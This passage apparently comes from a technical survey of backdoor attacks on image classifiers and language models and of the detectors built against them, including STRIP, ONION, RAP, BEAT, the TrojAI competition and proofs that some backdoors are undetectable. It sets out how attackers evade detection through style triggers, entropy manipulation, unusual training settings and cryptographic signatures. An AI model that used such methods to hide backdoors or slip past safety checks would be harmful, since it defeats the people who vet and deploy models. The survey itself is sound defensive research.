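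Input-dependent triggers should remove even more of the signal STRIP uses. Nguyen and Tran's networks mostly ignore a trigger made for a different image, and blending an input with a second image effectively produces a different image. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* reports that STRIP also failed to detect its trigger, though the test used only 20 images.

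An attacker who controls training can also manipulate the entropy directly. Gao and colleagues tried this by blending triggered images with clean ones, giving the blends random labels and adding them to the training data. The attack success rate (ASR) was still 99.95%, and triggered images now produced about the same entropy as clean ones. But the entropy for clean images was above 3 bits, close to the maximum, which would warn a defender that something was wrong.

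*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) removed this warning sign by retraining a network so that both clean and triggered images scored close to what clean images had scored in the original network. Evading the filter this way only slightly lowered the ASR, from 99.97% to 95.16%, and clean accuracy, from 99.12% to 97.36%.

### Filters for text

Text can't be blended like images, so Gao and colleagues suggested replacing random words instead. Every blended image keeps a faint version of the trigger, but replacing words either leaves a one-word trigger intact or removes it completely. Each copy that loses the trigger raises the average entropy. *RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested STRIP on five sets of reviews and online comments, with one rare word as the trigger and a false-alarm rate of about 1%. STRIP missed between 4% and 73% of the triggered texts.

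Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, took a different approach and examined the text without consulting the suspect model. A trigger such as "cf" looks out of place in a film review, and a language model can detect this. ONION uses GPT-2 to calculate the perplexity of the whole text, p₀, and its perplexity without word i, pᵢ. The word's suspicion score is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

ONION scores each word by how much more probable the text becomes without it. It deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and gives the rest of the text to the suspect model. In one review, it deleted the trigger "mn" and also the ordinary word "screen", but losing "screen" hardly changed the meaning.

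GPT-2 gave text defenders a good ready-made model of normal input, which image defenders lacked. An attacker who trains a classifier can change the entropy that STRIP measures, but cannot change the perplexity that GPT-2 assigns to a given text, and so can only look for a trigger whose perplexity is normal.

Against five attacks that insert words or sentences, ONION reduced the attack success rate by 56 percentage points on average and clean accuracy by about 1 point. For one attack on film reviews, the success rate was 18% when ONION deleted the trigger word and 100% when it did not.

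ONION was less reliable when the trigger was a whole sentence, since deleting one word from a natural sentence changes its perplexity very little. Yang and colleagues found that it missed 99–100% of such triggers in reviews, although in the original tests it reduced the attack success rate by 22 to 63 points. ONION also deleted some swear words from offensive comments, because swear words can also raise perplexity, and the classifier then judged the comments harmless.

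RAP returns to the idea that the trigger dominates, but uses a perturbation designed for the suspect model. The defender chooses a label to protect, such as "positive" for reviews, and then:

1. picks a rare word and adjusts only its embedding, until adding the word to clean positive reviews lowers the model's confidence in "positive" by a moderate amount, for example 0.1;
2. adds this word to each incoming review that the model labels positive, and runs the model again;
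3. flags the review if the confidence falls by less than a threshold set on clean reviews.

Yang and colleagues first checked that the trigger outweighs the surrounding text. When they put the trigger "cf" into a string of 200 random words, the model still labeled the text positive more than 99% of the time. A planted word strong enough to affect ordinary reviews should therefore have little effect on reviews containing the trigger.

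At a false alarm rate of about 1%, RAP missed at most 1.4% of triggered reviews. It did nearly as well on offensive comments, except for one attack on one dataset, where it missed 9.7%. It runs the model only twice per input, whereas ONION recalculates perplexity once for every word. But the attacks tested all used fixed words or sentences. Yang and colleagues thought attackers might switch to triggers that vary with the input, or train the model to resist perturbations on clean text so that perturbation affects clean and triggered inputs alike.

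### Syntactic and style triggers

ONION's weakness was easier to exploit, and a group that included some of the same researchers soon did so. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses a sentence structure as the trigger. A program paraphrases each review so that it begins with a subordinate clause, as in "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." The paraphrase contains no out-of-place words for ONION to delete.

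Averaged over three datasets and three victim models, ONION lowered this attack's ASR by less than 1.2 percentage points, compared with more than 40 for attacks that insert words or sentences. The paraphrased reviews had an average GPT-2 perplexity of 187, compared with 224 for ordinary reviews, so the triggered text was more natural than the clean text by this measure. The attack required poisoning a large share of the training data, 20–30%.

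Qi, Li and colleagues then tested two defenses. Translating film reviews into Chinese and back left the ASR against a BERT classifier at 92%. Paraphrasing every review into a common sentence structure reduced the ASR from 98% to 62%, but clean accuracy fell from 91% to 79%. They judged both defenses impractical. The second also shows how much it helps a defender to know the type of trigger, though real defenders seldom have that information.

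Style triggers have the same advantage over ONION, and they also work on current language models. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite prompts in various styles and planted backdoors that add an attacker's web address to the answer. The table shows the share of prompts that ONION flagged, across two datasets and two scoring models.

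| Prompts | Flagged by ONION |
|---|---|
| Clean | 1.5–3% |
| Trigger word | 78.5–83% |
| Trigger sentence | 8–10% |
| Biblical style | 0% |
| Legal style | 0–0.5% |

ONION flagged biblical and legal prompts less often than clean ones, so lowering its threshold would flag more innocent users' prompts before it flagged the attacker's. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports a similar result for emotional tone. On news articles, the paper's attack still succeeded 98–100% of the time after ONION filtered the text.

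Some success rates for style triggers may be too high. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) points out that rewriting a sentence in another style can change its true label, in which case the output counted as an error is actually correct. This problem doesn't affect the attacks by Wei and colleagues that insert a web address into the output, because a clean model wouldn't normally write that address.

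### Testing a chat model's refusals

A filter for a chat model also has to handle open-ended output. If a trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests, each request produces a different answer, so a defender can't check whether one label stays constant. *Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BEAT, which avoids this problem by monitoring refusals, because they sound much the same for every request.

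BEAT uses a probe, which is a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, such as one for a program to break into a government database. It appends the user's message to the probe and checks whether the model still refuses. A message without the trigger, even a harmful one, changes little. A message with the trigger switches off the refusals, so the model starts to answer the probe as well. BEAT therefore looks for a change in the model's response to a known request, whereas STRIP adds random material to the suspect input and treats an unchanged output as a sign of a trigger.

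BEAT needs no access to the weights or to output probabilities. It samples K = 10 answers to the probe alone and 10 to the probe with the message, keeps the first ten words of each, and uses a small language model to turn them into vectors v and v′. It then pairs the two sets so that the average distance is as small as possible:

D = min over pairings π of (1/K) Σₖ [1 − cos(vₖ, v′_π(k))]

If D is above a threshold, BEAT treats the message as triggered. BEAT can store and reuse the model's answers to the probe alone, so each message needs only one new set of samples. Longer samples made detection worse, because the model refuses in its first few words and the rest is mostly noise.

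Yi and colleagues tested BEAT against a trigger word, a phrase and a longer string on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, and also on the five poisoned models from the SaTML contest. The average ROC-AUC was 0.996, and BEAT caught every triggered message at a false-alarm rate of 5%. That rate would still burden a public service. If one message in 10,000 were triggered, the filter would raise about 500 false alarms for each attack it caught. However, a ROC-AUC this high suggests that a stricter threshold might also work.

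With a syntactic trigger, BEAT's ROC-AUC fell to 0.937, or 0.965 when it averaged the results of three probes. ONION scored 0.758 on the same attack. Yi and colleagues had expected syntactic triggers to be harder to detect, since appending the message to another request might disrupt its structure. They suggest that the trigger survives because a sentence structure leaves a statistical pattern in short runs of words.

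BEAT also detects jailbreaks, with an average ROC-AUC above 0.96. A filter doesn't have to distinguish jailbreaks from backdoor triggers, as a search for planted triggers does, because the operator wants to block both. BEAT's main limitation is that it covers only backdoors that affect refusals. The insecure-code backdoor in Anthropic's sleeper agents might not affect them, so BEAT would probably miss it. A defender could design a different probe for that backdoor, but would first have to suspect that it exists.

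### Topics and conversations as triggers

STRIP, RAP and BEAT all need the trigger to keep working when the text or image around it changes. Triggers that aren't fixed strings can do this too. Wei and colleagues simulated a help desk in which an attacker hides biblical-sounding sentences in otherwise ordinary support tickets, and the backdoor worked at least 97% of the time on all four models tested. The syntactic trigger in *Hidden Killer* mostly kept working after translation into Chinese and back.

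A trigger is harder to detect when it is a topic, such as the obsession with Harry Potter that activates Haselhorst and colleagues' backdoor. The text version of STRIP replaces random words, which would gradually remove the obsession along with the rest of the message. Appending the message to a probe leaves it intact but creates a prompt about two subjects, and whether the backdoor still activates depends on how the attacker trained it.

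An attacker who knows about BEAT could train the model to refuse whenever a triggered message follows another harmful request. Yi and colleagues tested adaptive attacks that used lower poisoning rates and the syntactic trigger, but they did not test this one.

If a trigger is spread over several turns of a conversation, a filter that checks each message separately never receives the whole trigger. The defender could keep the context intact by sending the probe as the next message after the full conversation. But this requires reprocessing a growing conversation at every turn, and it could still fail if the backdoor requires a particular final message.

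Topic triggers also mean that a filter can block ordinary users even when its alarms are correct. Almost nobody types "cf" or "mn" into a film review by accident, so blocking those words affects few users. But one of the backdoors that Mahmoud and colleagues studied gives harmful advice whenever the prompt names a certain country. A perfect filter for it would turn away everyone who asks about that country, so the operator would do better to replace the model.

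## How backdoor detectors were tested and what the tests missed

Most of the defenses described so far did well in the papers that introduced them and worse when other people tested them. Adaptive attackers explain much of this, but not all. Qiu and colleagues looked for failures of Neural Cleanse and two other detectors using only the kinds of backdoor each was meant to catch, none of them designed to evade detection. One of the detectors, ABS, looks for single neurons that can switch the network's answer. It missed a backdoor that was planted by poisoning 11% of the data and worked nearly 100% of the time. The original tests had covered too few cases to expose these gaps.

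### The usual experiment

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses from 2018 to 2025, almost all from nine leading security and AI conferences. In a typical paper, the designers tested their defense on three datasets and one to three types of network, against one to five attacks. More than 73% of the defenses were tested on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The two most common attacks were the BadNets patch and a blended trigger, both from 2017. The newest of the five most common attacks dates from 2021, so a defense could pass the usual tests without being tested against the attack that Qi and colleagues published in 2022.

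Most of the attacks used in these tests were also dirty-label attacks with visible triggers. Testing mostly on such attacks can miss major weaknesses in a defense. In Zeng and colleagues' 2026 cross-test, for example, BEEAR and CROW left clean-label backdoors almost intact.

Detector designers have good reason to reuse the datasets and attacks of earlier papers, since otherwise nobody could compare the results. Small datasets also reduce the computation needed, because testing a detector properly can require dozens of backdoored networks. But if everyone tunes their methods on the same few cases, good results on those cases gradually become weaker evidence that the methods work on others.

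Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of the defenses had some test against an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences), which contradicts the claim in their introduction that such tests almost never happen. Their count doesn't measure how hard the attacker tried. For example, Tang and colleagues varied only the trigger's appearance when they attacked their own defense, SCAn. Qi and colleagues later got past SCAn by also changing how they labeled the triggered images.

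Papers also varied in what they measured. At AI conferences, about 65% reported the attack success rate (ASR) and 48% reported clean accuracy. At security conferences, the shares were 80% and 39%. The ASR means little without clean accuracy, because a defense can always bring the ASR to zero by ruining the network's accuracy. Few papers gave the running time, and most did not discuss what the defense does to a clean model. The effect on clean models matters to anyone who routinely downloads models, since most of those models are probably clean.

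Abad and colleagues then ran 16 published defenses themselves, using five attacks, four network designs and three datasets of increasing difficulty, which took more than 170 days of computing time. On handwritten digits, the best defense kept clean accuracy at about 99% with an ASR below 10%. On ImageNet, only Metasift worked. It brought the ASR close to zero and kept accuracy between 66% and 80%, while every other defense either left the backdoor working or ruined the network. But on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, Metasift stopped a clean-label attack only by reducing accuracy to single digits. Better settings might have made some of these defenses work. Still, published results on small images would have given a user little idea of which defense would work on large ones.

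### A competition with hidden models

TrojAI was the most ambitious attempt to test detectors more strictly. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced the program in February 2019, and work began in 2020. Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026. In the program's scenario, a customer receives a finished model from an outside supplier and has to decide whether to trust it, without seeing the training data.

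NIST ran the tests in rounds. For each round, the test team trained a new collection of models, about half of them with backdoors, and split it into a training set, a test set and, in most rounds, a holdout set. Anyone could download the training set, whose labels showed which models had backdoors. NIST kept the other sets secret. The research teams submitted their detectors as packaged software, which NIST ran on machines with no internet connection. This stopped the teams from examining the test models by hand, so detection had to be fully automatic.

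Teams could resubmit roughly every 12 hours. A team that kept adjusting its detector based on its scores could slowly fit the detector to the test set without seeing the models. NIST used the holdout set to check for this.

The first round, in June 2020, had 1,200 image classifiers. In later image rounds, some triggers worked only on one class, in one part of the picture or in one color, and others changed the color of the whole image, like an Instagram filter. Text classifiers followed in 2021, then object detectors, game-playing agents and malware detectors. The first round with large language models came in April 2024, and two rounds that year tested removing backdoors instead of detecting them. In all, the team built 19,264 models for 27 datasets. It also made the training sets smaller over time, because a real defender rarely has hundreds of labeled examples. Some late rounds supplied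 only one clean model and one backdoored model.

Even the choice of score affected what the teams worked on. At first NIST ranked detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives a clean model a probability p of having a backdoor, its penalty is

−ln(1 − p)

The penalty for assigning probability p to the wrong answer is 0.69 for p = 0.5, 2.30 for p = 0.9 and 6.91 for p = 0.999, and grows without limit as p approaches 1. A few confident mistakes can therefore outweigh many correct answers. In one image round, a detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.71, so it ranked models better than chance, but its average penalty was 6.19, far worse than the 0.69 it would have received by answering 0.5 every time. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme values, which improved their scores but not their detection. NIST eventually made ROC-AUC the main measure.

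ROC-AUC measures how well a detector ranks models, so a detector can score well without a threshold for calling a model backdoored. A customer with a single model has nothing to rank it against and needs a yes or no. Qiu and colleagues found that MNTD, the third detector they examined, had a good ROC-AUC across many models, but they judged it unusable for deciding about a single one.

### Reading backdoors from the weights

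MNTD is a meta-classifier, a classifier that takes a whole model as its input and estimates whether the model has a backdoor. In TrojAI, most meta-classifiers worked on the weights, an approach that Reese and colleagues call weight analysis. The procedure has three steps:

1. Collect many models and label each as clean or backdoored.
2. Reduce each model to a list of numbers, such as the minimum, maximum, average and spread of the weights in every layer.
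3. Train an ordinary classifier on these lists, then apply it to the suspect model.

This method needs no input data or trigger search. Once the classifier is trained, checking a model is fast. One team's method took about ten minutes for the whole first round on malware detectors.

A simple method from the team at the University of California San Diego shows how a backdoor can leave a mark in the weights. The last layer of an image classifier gives each class c the score

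s_c = Σⱼ w_cj hⱼ

where the hⱼ are the activations of the layer before, which are usually zero or positive. (The formula leaves out the constant that networks often add.) If a trigger has to send images of every kind to class t, then s_t has to be high for many different combinations of activations. Training tends to achieve this by making the weights of class t more positive overall. The team therefore added up the weights for each class and tested whether one total stood apart, using

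Q = (gap between the largest total and the next) / (range of all totals)

If nine classes had totals ranging from 1.0 to 1.9 and the tenth had 4.0, Q would be 2.1 / 3.0, or 0.7. Like Neural Cleanse, the test assumes that the trigger works on images of every class. Normal variation differs between network designs, so the team suggested using many known models to set the threshold.

Methods that look at individual weights also have trouble because the neurons in a layer have no natural order. Swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the list of weights but not what the network does, so the weight in position 500 can have completely different roles in two networks trained from different random starting points. One team dealt with this by sorting the weights in each layer by size before comparing models. For classifiers of handwritten digits trained from random starts, sorting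 raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. For classifiers that all came from the same pretrained network, sorting made detection worse, in one case lowering the ROC-AUC from 1.00 to 0.80, because the neurons were still in the same order and sorting threw away that useful information.

Weight analysis works better when the suspect models share a known ancestor, because the defender can subtract the ancestor's weights and examine only what changed. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this made some rounds easier. The test team trained models from scratch where it could, but it fine-tuned existing models for all the language-model rounds because training those from scratch cost too much.

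For a fixed dataset and type of trigger, weight analysis also got worse at detecting backdoors as models grew. This may be because a large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes. But a larger model also gives the detection classifier more numbers to learn from, which requires more training examples, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### Searching for triggers in the rounds

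The other main approach was trigger inversion, which Reese and colleagues describe as arguably the most successful in the competition, especially with larger models. The team led by Purdue University built PICCOLO, DBS and BAIT, and its detectors had a ROC-AUC of at least 0.90 in every round for which the final report lists them. Another team's inversion methods were less consistent, scoring 0.61 to 0.71 in three of the image rounds, then 0.95 in the first text round.

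Competition also made inversion much faster. Running a separate search for every class is slow, so one Purdue method, K-Arm, worked on one class at a time and spent more time on those whose trigger was shrinking fastest. This cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with two earlier methods. Older scanners needed about 50 hours to check an object detector, a model that finds several objects in one picture, but NIST allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN cut the time to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising parts of the search early.

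Inversion and meta-classification overlapped. An inversion search often returns many candidate triggers, including some that nobody planted. TopoTrigger, a method from the research institute SRI, turned the candidates' shape, color and success rate into a list of numbers, which a trained classifier used to decide whether the model was backdoored. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training models. Such a detector searches for a trigger and also learns what backdoored models in a particular round look like.

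### Tuning to the round

Two rounds with object detectors show how much the variety of test models could matter. Round 10 used a single dataset and two network designs. A meta-classifier based on individual weights had a ROC-AUC of 0.96, and ODSCAN had 0.95. Round 13 used several datasets and more designs. ODSCAN scored 0.93, a different weight-based method scored 0.75, and the meta-classifier fell to 0.52, about the same as guessing. A user who saw only the round 10 results would have had no reason to prefer ODSCAN and might have chosen the meta-classifier for its speed.

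Reese and colleagues describe overfitting as a constant problem. Detectors overfit to the training models, or to peculiarities of one round, and did worse on other data or other kinds of backdoor. Many worked on new network designs and source datasets but were extremely sensitive to the trigger's properties and to settings such as the learning rate and the number of training passes. Combining several detectors improved results on the test sets but not reliably on the holdout sets. Combinations of detectors from several teams did better than those from a single team, presumably because the teams' detectors made different mistakes.

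The general idea behind a detector often carried over to a new kind of data, but the teams had to do substantial work beyond retraining each time to make it run on text, games or malware. One exception was an SRI detector for game-playing agents, which measures how strongly each part of the agent's view affects its next action. It had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in one game and 0.98 in another without any adjustment. But switching between games is a much smaller change than moving from images to language. In the review by Abad and colleagues, only 20 of the 160 defenses they classified by type of data worked on more than one type.

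Detection was very easy in the first language-model round because the test team had trained each model to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed text, and the models memorized both word for word. Given only the word "mercury", for example, one model would complete the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer". BAIT exploited this memorization by looking for text that a model continues in the same way whatever the prompt, and it had a ROC-AUC of 1.00. An SRI method that scores how much the beginning of a sequence reveals about its end also had a ROC-AUC of 1.00.

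BAIT also scored 1.00 on its first attempt at a revised version of the round, without tuning, so it had not merely adapted to one set of models. But the revised round came from the same competition, and BAIT did much worse in later tests by other groups.

Perfect scores in this round are also weak evidence of low error rates, because there were only 12 test models. If six were clean, a detector that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the six.

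The test team noticed the memorized wording and changed its method. In later models, the trigger was still a fixed phrase, but the response varied. One model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product related to the question. The program never tested text triggers that affect a whole passage, such as a writing style, although its image rounds had included equivalent triggers.

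The rounds on removal used a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

If a repair cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 10% and keeps 95% of the accuracy, its score is 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.855. For language models, the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, replaces accuracy. In the image round, a method that corrects the network's activations at run time scored at least 0.94, but its designers had first trained it on 288 similar networks. In the language-model round, the best entry on a leaderboard from December 2024 scored 0.52.

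Reese and colleagues conclude that the methods they tried can reduce the threat, but that defenders can't be sure a repaired model is clean. Measuring fidelity wouldn't settle the question, because it measures the attack success rate immediately after the repair. The purified image networks that Min and colleagues studied would have scored well, although a few poisoned images were enough to restore their backdoors.

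### Backdoors that work less often

To enter a round, a backdoored model had to meet a minimum attack success rate (ASR). This made sense for a competition, because a model whose backdoor hardly works is arguably not backdoored. But an attacker may not need a reliable trigger. A trigger that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A less reliable backdoor may also need fewer poisoned examples and be harder to detect.

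The test team had kept many of the models it excluded from the rounds, and it used some of them to test whether the detectors depended on strong backdoors. The first test used a question-answering round from August 2023. The organizers had required backdoored models in that round to score above 0.75 on triggered inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the model's answer matches the attacker's. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The team ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on these weaker backdoors, with the original clean models for comparison. The median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, and the scores of the detectors that had done best in the original round did not fall noticeably more than the others.

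The same test on the first language-model round gave a different result. Models in that round were accepted only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, and the researchers found 12 rejected models in which every trigger fell short of that threshold. They ran the best detector from each team on these models. Four of the detectors had a ROC-AUC of 1.00 on the original models, but their results on the weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst was close to chance.

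Twelve models are too few to say how far any one detector really fell. Suppose that six clean models served as the comparison. For m backdoored and n clean models, the standard error of a ROC-AUC at chance level is

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn)) = √(19 / 864) ≈ 0.15

A detector with a true ROC-AUC of 0.7 could then easily score near 0.5, though a score that low would be much harder to reconcile with the original score of 1.00. A trigger that worked 90% of the time would also have counted as "weaker."

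Memorization may explain why the two rounds differed, though the team did not test this. At least two of the detectors with perfect scores in the language-model round searched for text that the model had memorized, and a model with a less reliable backdoor has probably memorized that text less thoroughly. The question-answering models were smaller, and their detectors had to rely on other signs.

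### Changing only the training settings

The TrojAI team found its weak backdoors among leftover models. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that built CodeScan, asked what happens if an attacker deliberately departs from the usual training settings. Their attacker fine-tunes a text classifier on poisoned data and publishes it. The attacker adds no special term to the loss, invents no new trigger and needs no details of the detector.

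They compared three ways of training:

| Training | Poisoning rate | Learning rate | When training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the ASR reaches 70% |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the ASR reaches 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes over the data |

The main experiment used RoBERTa-Base, a language model from 2019, with one dataset of film reviews and one of hate speech. The triggers were a rare word, a sentence and a sentence structure. The detectors were PICCOLO, DBS and a meta-classifier based on the winning entry in a 2022 detection contest. Conservative and aggressive training both made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. On the hate-speech data, the share of backdoored models the meta-classifier caught fell from 100% to zero. Experiments with three other models, the largest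 with 1 billion parameters, showed a similar trend.

Conservative and aggressive training defeated the detectors in different ways. Conservative training stops as soon as the backdoor works well enough, so the model never fits the poisoned examples closely. For a sentence trigger, the loss that the search tries to minimize was about 5.0 at the true trigger, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. With a loss that high, a detector may reject the true trigger even if its search finds it. Aggressive training makes the model respond only to the exact trigger. The loss is then nearly flat around the trigger and falls steeply only very close to it, so gradients give the search almost no guidance. Nguyen and Tran had to train their image classifiers on deliberate near misses to get a similar effect, but here a higher learning rate and more training passes were enough.

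The meta-classifier failed because aggressive training moved the weights much further from their starting point than in any model it had learned from. To build it, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) trained 100 models, half of them with backdoors, according to an earlier version of the paper. They drew the settings from the ranges TrojAI used, with learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.00004 and poisoning rates between 1% and 10%. The attacker's learning rates and lower poisoning rate were only just outside these ranges, although 200 passes is a lot of training.

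The earlier version also tests the detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers from a TrojAI round. PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored models, and DBS and the meta-classifier caught 69% each. On the film reviews, which are also a sentiment task, PICCOLO caught almost none, even after moderate training. The film-review result is perhaps more worrying, because no attacker had tried to evade detection.

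In the main experiment, Yan and colleagues counted only how many backdoored models each detector caught, so we can't compare false alarms. They studied two-label classifiers rather than chat models, and their attacker controls the training. An attacker who can only add documents to the training set can lower the poisoning rate but can't choose the learning rate. Part of the problem may be easy to fix. The 2024 version of the paper suggests training meta-classifiers on models trained with a wider range of settings, although an attacker could then look for settings outside the new range.

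### What standard benchmarks made possible

The field still needed standard tests. When every group chooses its own models, triggers and definition of success, the results can hardly be compared, as with the conflicting reports on CROW. TrojAI gave all its teams the same models and the same measure of success. Its hidden test sets also removed the easiest ways to produce a flattering result, such as choosing the threshold after seeing the answers.

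Some of the progress would have been unlikely without TrojAI. Few university groups could train thousands of backdoored models, and the program's time limits forced teams to make trigger inversion practical. The public datasets also helped critics. Yan and colleagues could say precisely which settings were "normal" because TrojAI had published them, and the test team could study weaker backdoors because it had kept more than 28,000 leftover models. Benchmarks also don't have to use small, uniform tests. In ToxScreen, which has roughly 800 models, defenders must find the planted trigger, so a detector gets no credit for recognizing how a model was fine-tuned.

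The test team also tried to make its attacks harder to detect. For one malware round, it first checked which existing detector worked best, then found a way to choose triggers that lowered that detector's ROC-AUC from 0.87 overall to 0.62. Over several years, the rounds worked somewhat like an attacker slowly adapting to the detectors.

But the order of events still favored the defenders. In each round, NIST published labeled examples of the new backdoors, and the teams adjusted their detectors before the test began. A real attacker can wait until a detector is public and then choose the trigger, the poisoning rate and the training settings. Smaller training sets reduced the defenders' advantage, but the teams still saw examples of the backdoors before finalizing their detectors. One of the program's teams, at Indiana University Bloomington, did design an attack, called GRASP, to defeat gradient-based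 inversion. It evaded detectors that use this method while the backdoor kept working. A competition could routinely test detectors against such attacks by freezing the detectors, publishing their code and inviting attackers to submit the next set of models.

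## What can be proved about finding and removing backdoors

Experiments can show that a particular detector misses a particular backdoor, but not that every possible detector would. Several groups have therefore looked for proofs, using definitions that apply to any kind of data, including images and text. Some groups have proved that detection is impossible and others that defense is possible, but these results don't conflict, because they rest on different assumptions about what the attacker and the defender can do.

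### Hiding a backdoor with cryptography

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application slightly so that the classifier approves it, for example by changing the last digits of the requested amount.

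They call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the company's classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In one of their theorems the bank can only submit inputs, and in others it also has the weights.

The theorem about a bank that can only submit inputs covers every kind of classifier. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The company adds a check for a digital signature, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the company chose. Otherwise it works as before.

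The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two classifiers differ, so testing any feasible number of inputs wouldn't help. Someone who has seen other people's altered applications still can't produce a new one. The backdoor would probably also get past a run-time filter such as STRIP, which blends the input with another image, because blending would invalidate the signature and the prediction would look ordinary.

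A bank that can inspect the weights might notice the signature check, because this construction doesn't hide it. The theorems for full access cover far fewer models, namely networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random weights.

In the main version, each hidden unit has random weights g and an offset b, and computes cos(2π(g · x + b)) for an input x. The company chooses weights that look random but fit a secret key k, so that adding k to any input changes g · x by almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Since

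cos(2π(z + ½)) = −cos(2πz)

this reverses the sign of every unit and therefore the network's decision. The bank can have the weights and the training data and still be unable to tell that the random numbers are unusual, provided that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. Spectral filters fail because they look for a direction with unusual variance, whereas here only the fine structure along the secret direction is unusual. A second version, for networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, w · x + b), relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

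However, the cosine backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one version from the other to get the key. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that the full-access theorems require weights drawn from a known random distribution, and the weights of pretrained models are not.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that fine-tuning can fail to remove a backdoor. Any network can be rewritten as a somewhat larger one that gives the same outputs but has a gradient of zero for every loss function, so gradient descent never changes it. The dormant neurons that protected some backdoors in the Fine-Pruning experiments also had zero gradients on clean inputs. However, a defender who noticed that fine-tuning changed nothing would have good reason to be suspicious.

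### When a trigger is an ordinary feature

Another obstacle, besides cryptography, is that a backdoor can look like an ordinary feature of the training data. Suppose a training set has four photographs of cats and four of dogs, and two of the cats but none of the dogs wear hats. A network may learn that a hat means "cat", and then anyone can get a dog classified as a cat by putting a hat on it. The cats may really have worn the hats, or an attacker may have pasted them into the photographs.

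If the files are identical whether or not there was an attacker, a detector reports an attack with the same probability p in both cases. It is then right with probability p if there was an attacker and 1 − p if there was none. If the two cases are equally likely, it is right half the time, whatever p is.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) use real datasets to argue that every defense has to assume something about the clean data or the attack. They pasted hats onto ImageNet cats, and the hats then worked as a trigger. A tennis ball also worked as a trigger in a classifier trained on unaltered ImageNet photographs. One assumption a defense can make is latent separability. Another is that training on poisoned examples doesn't help the model with clean ones, but clean-label poisoning can violate this.

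Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on examples with a certain feature when k of its training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example helps. The assumption is appealing because it is tied to the attack's success. If some natural feature is stronger than the planted trigger, that feature would make a better trigger, and a defender has no reason to remove the planted one first.

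But an attacker's trigger doesn't have to be the strongest feature in the data. If tennis balls are the strongest feature, the defender removes photographs of tennis balls and leaves the planted backdoor in place. Removing those photographs may still make the model harder to manipulate, but an investigator can't use the result to determine whether someone tampered with the data.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved a more general limit. In their setup, a coin flip decides whether a training set is clean or partly poisoned, and the detector must determine which. The detector gets the whole training set and the exact probability distribution of clean data, which is more than a real defender has. It isn't given the distribution of poisoned data, but that distribution overlaps the clean one by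 at most a small amount β.

They then ask for one detector that has an error rate of at most α for every possible combination of clean data and attack. If there are |X| possible examples, and |X| is large, the training set must contain at least about

N = √( β · |X| · ln(1/(2α)) )

examples. If the number of possible examples is infinite, no detector is better than guessing in the worst case. A defender with only the finished model and some clean examples has less information, so the limit applies to that defender too.

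A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean data are spread evenly over all possible examples, and an attacker replaces them all with draws from a secret random subset. The replacement is undetectable until some example appears twice. As with shared birthdays in a group, the number of draws this takes is about the square root of the subset's size.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values with 256 levels each, so there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the detector would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ images, but CIFAR-10 has 60,000. For documents of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, the same formula gives a minimum of about 10²²⁵¹ documents.

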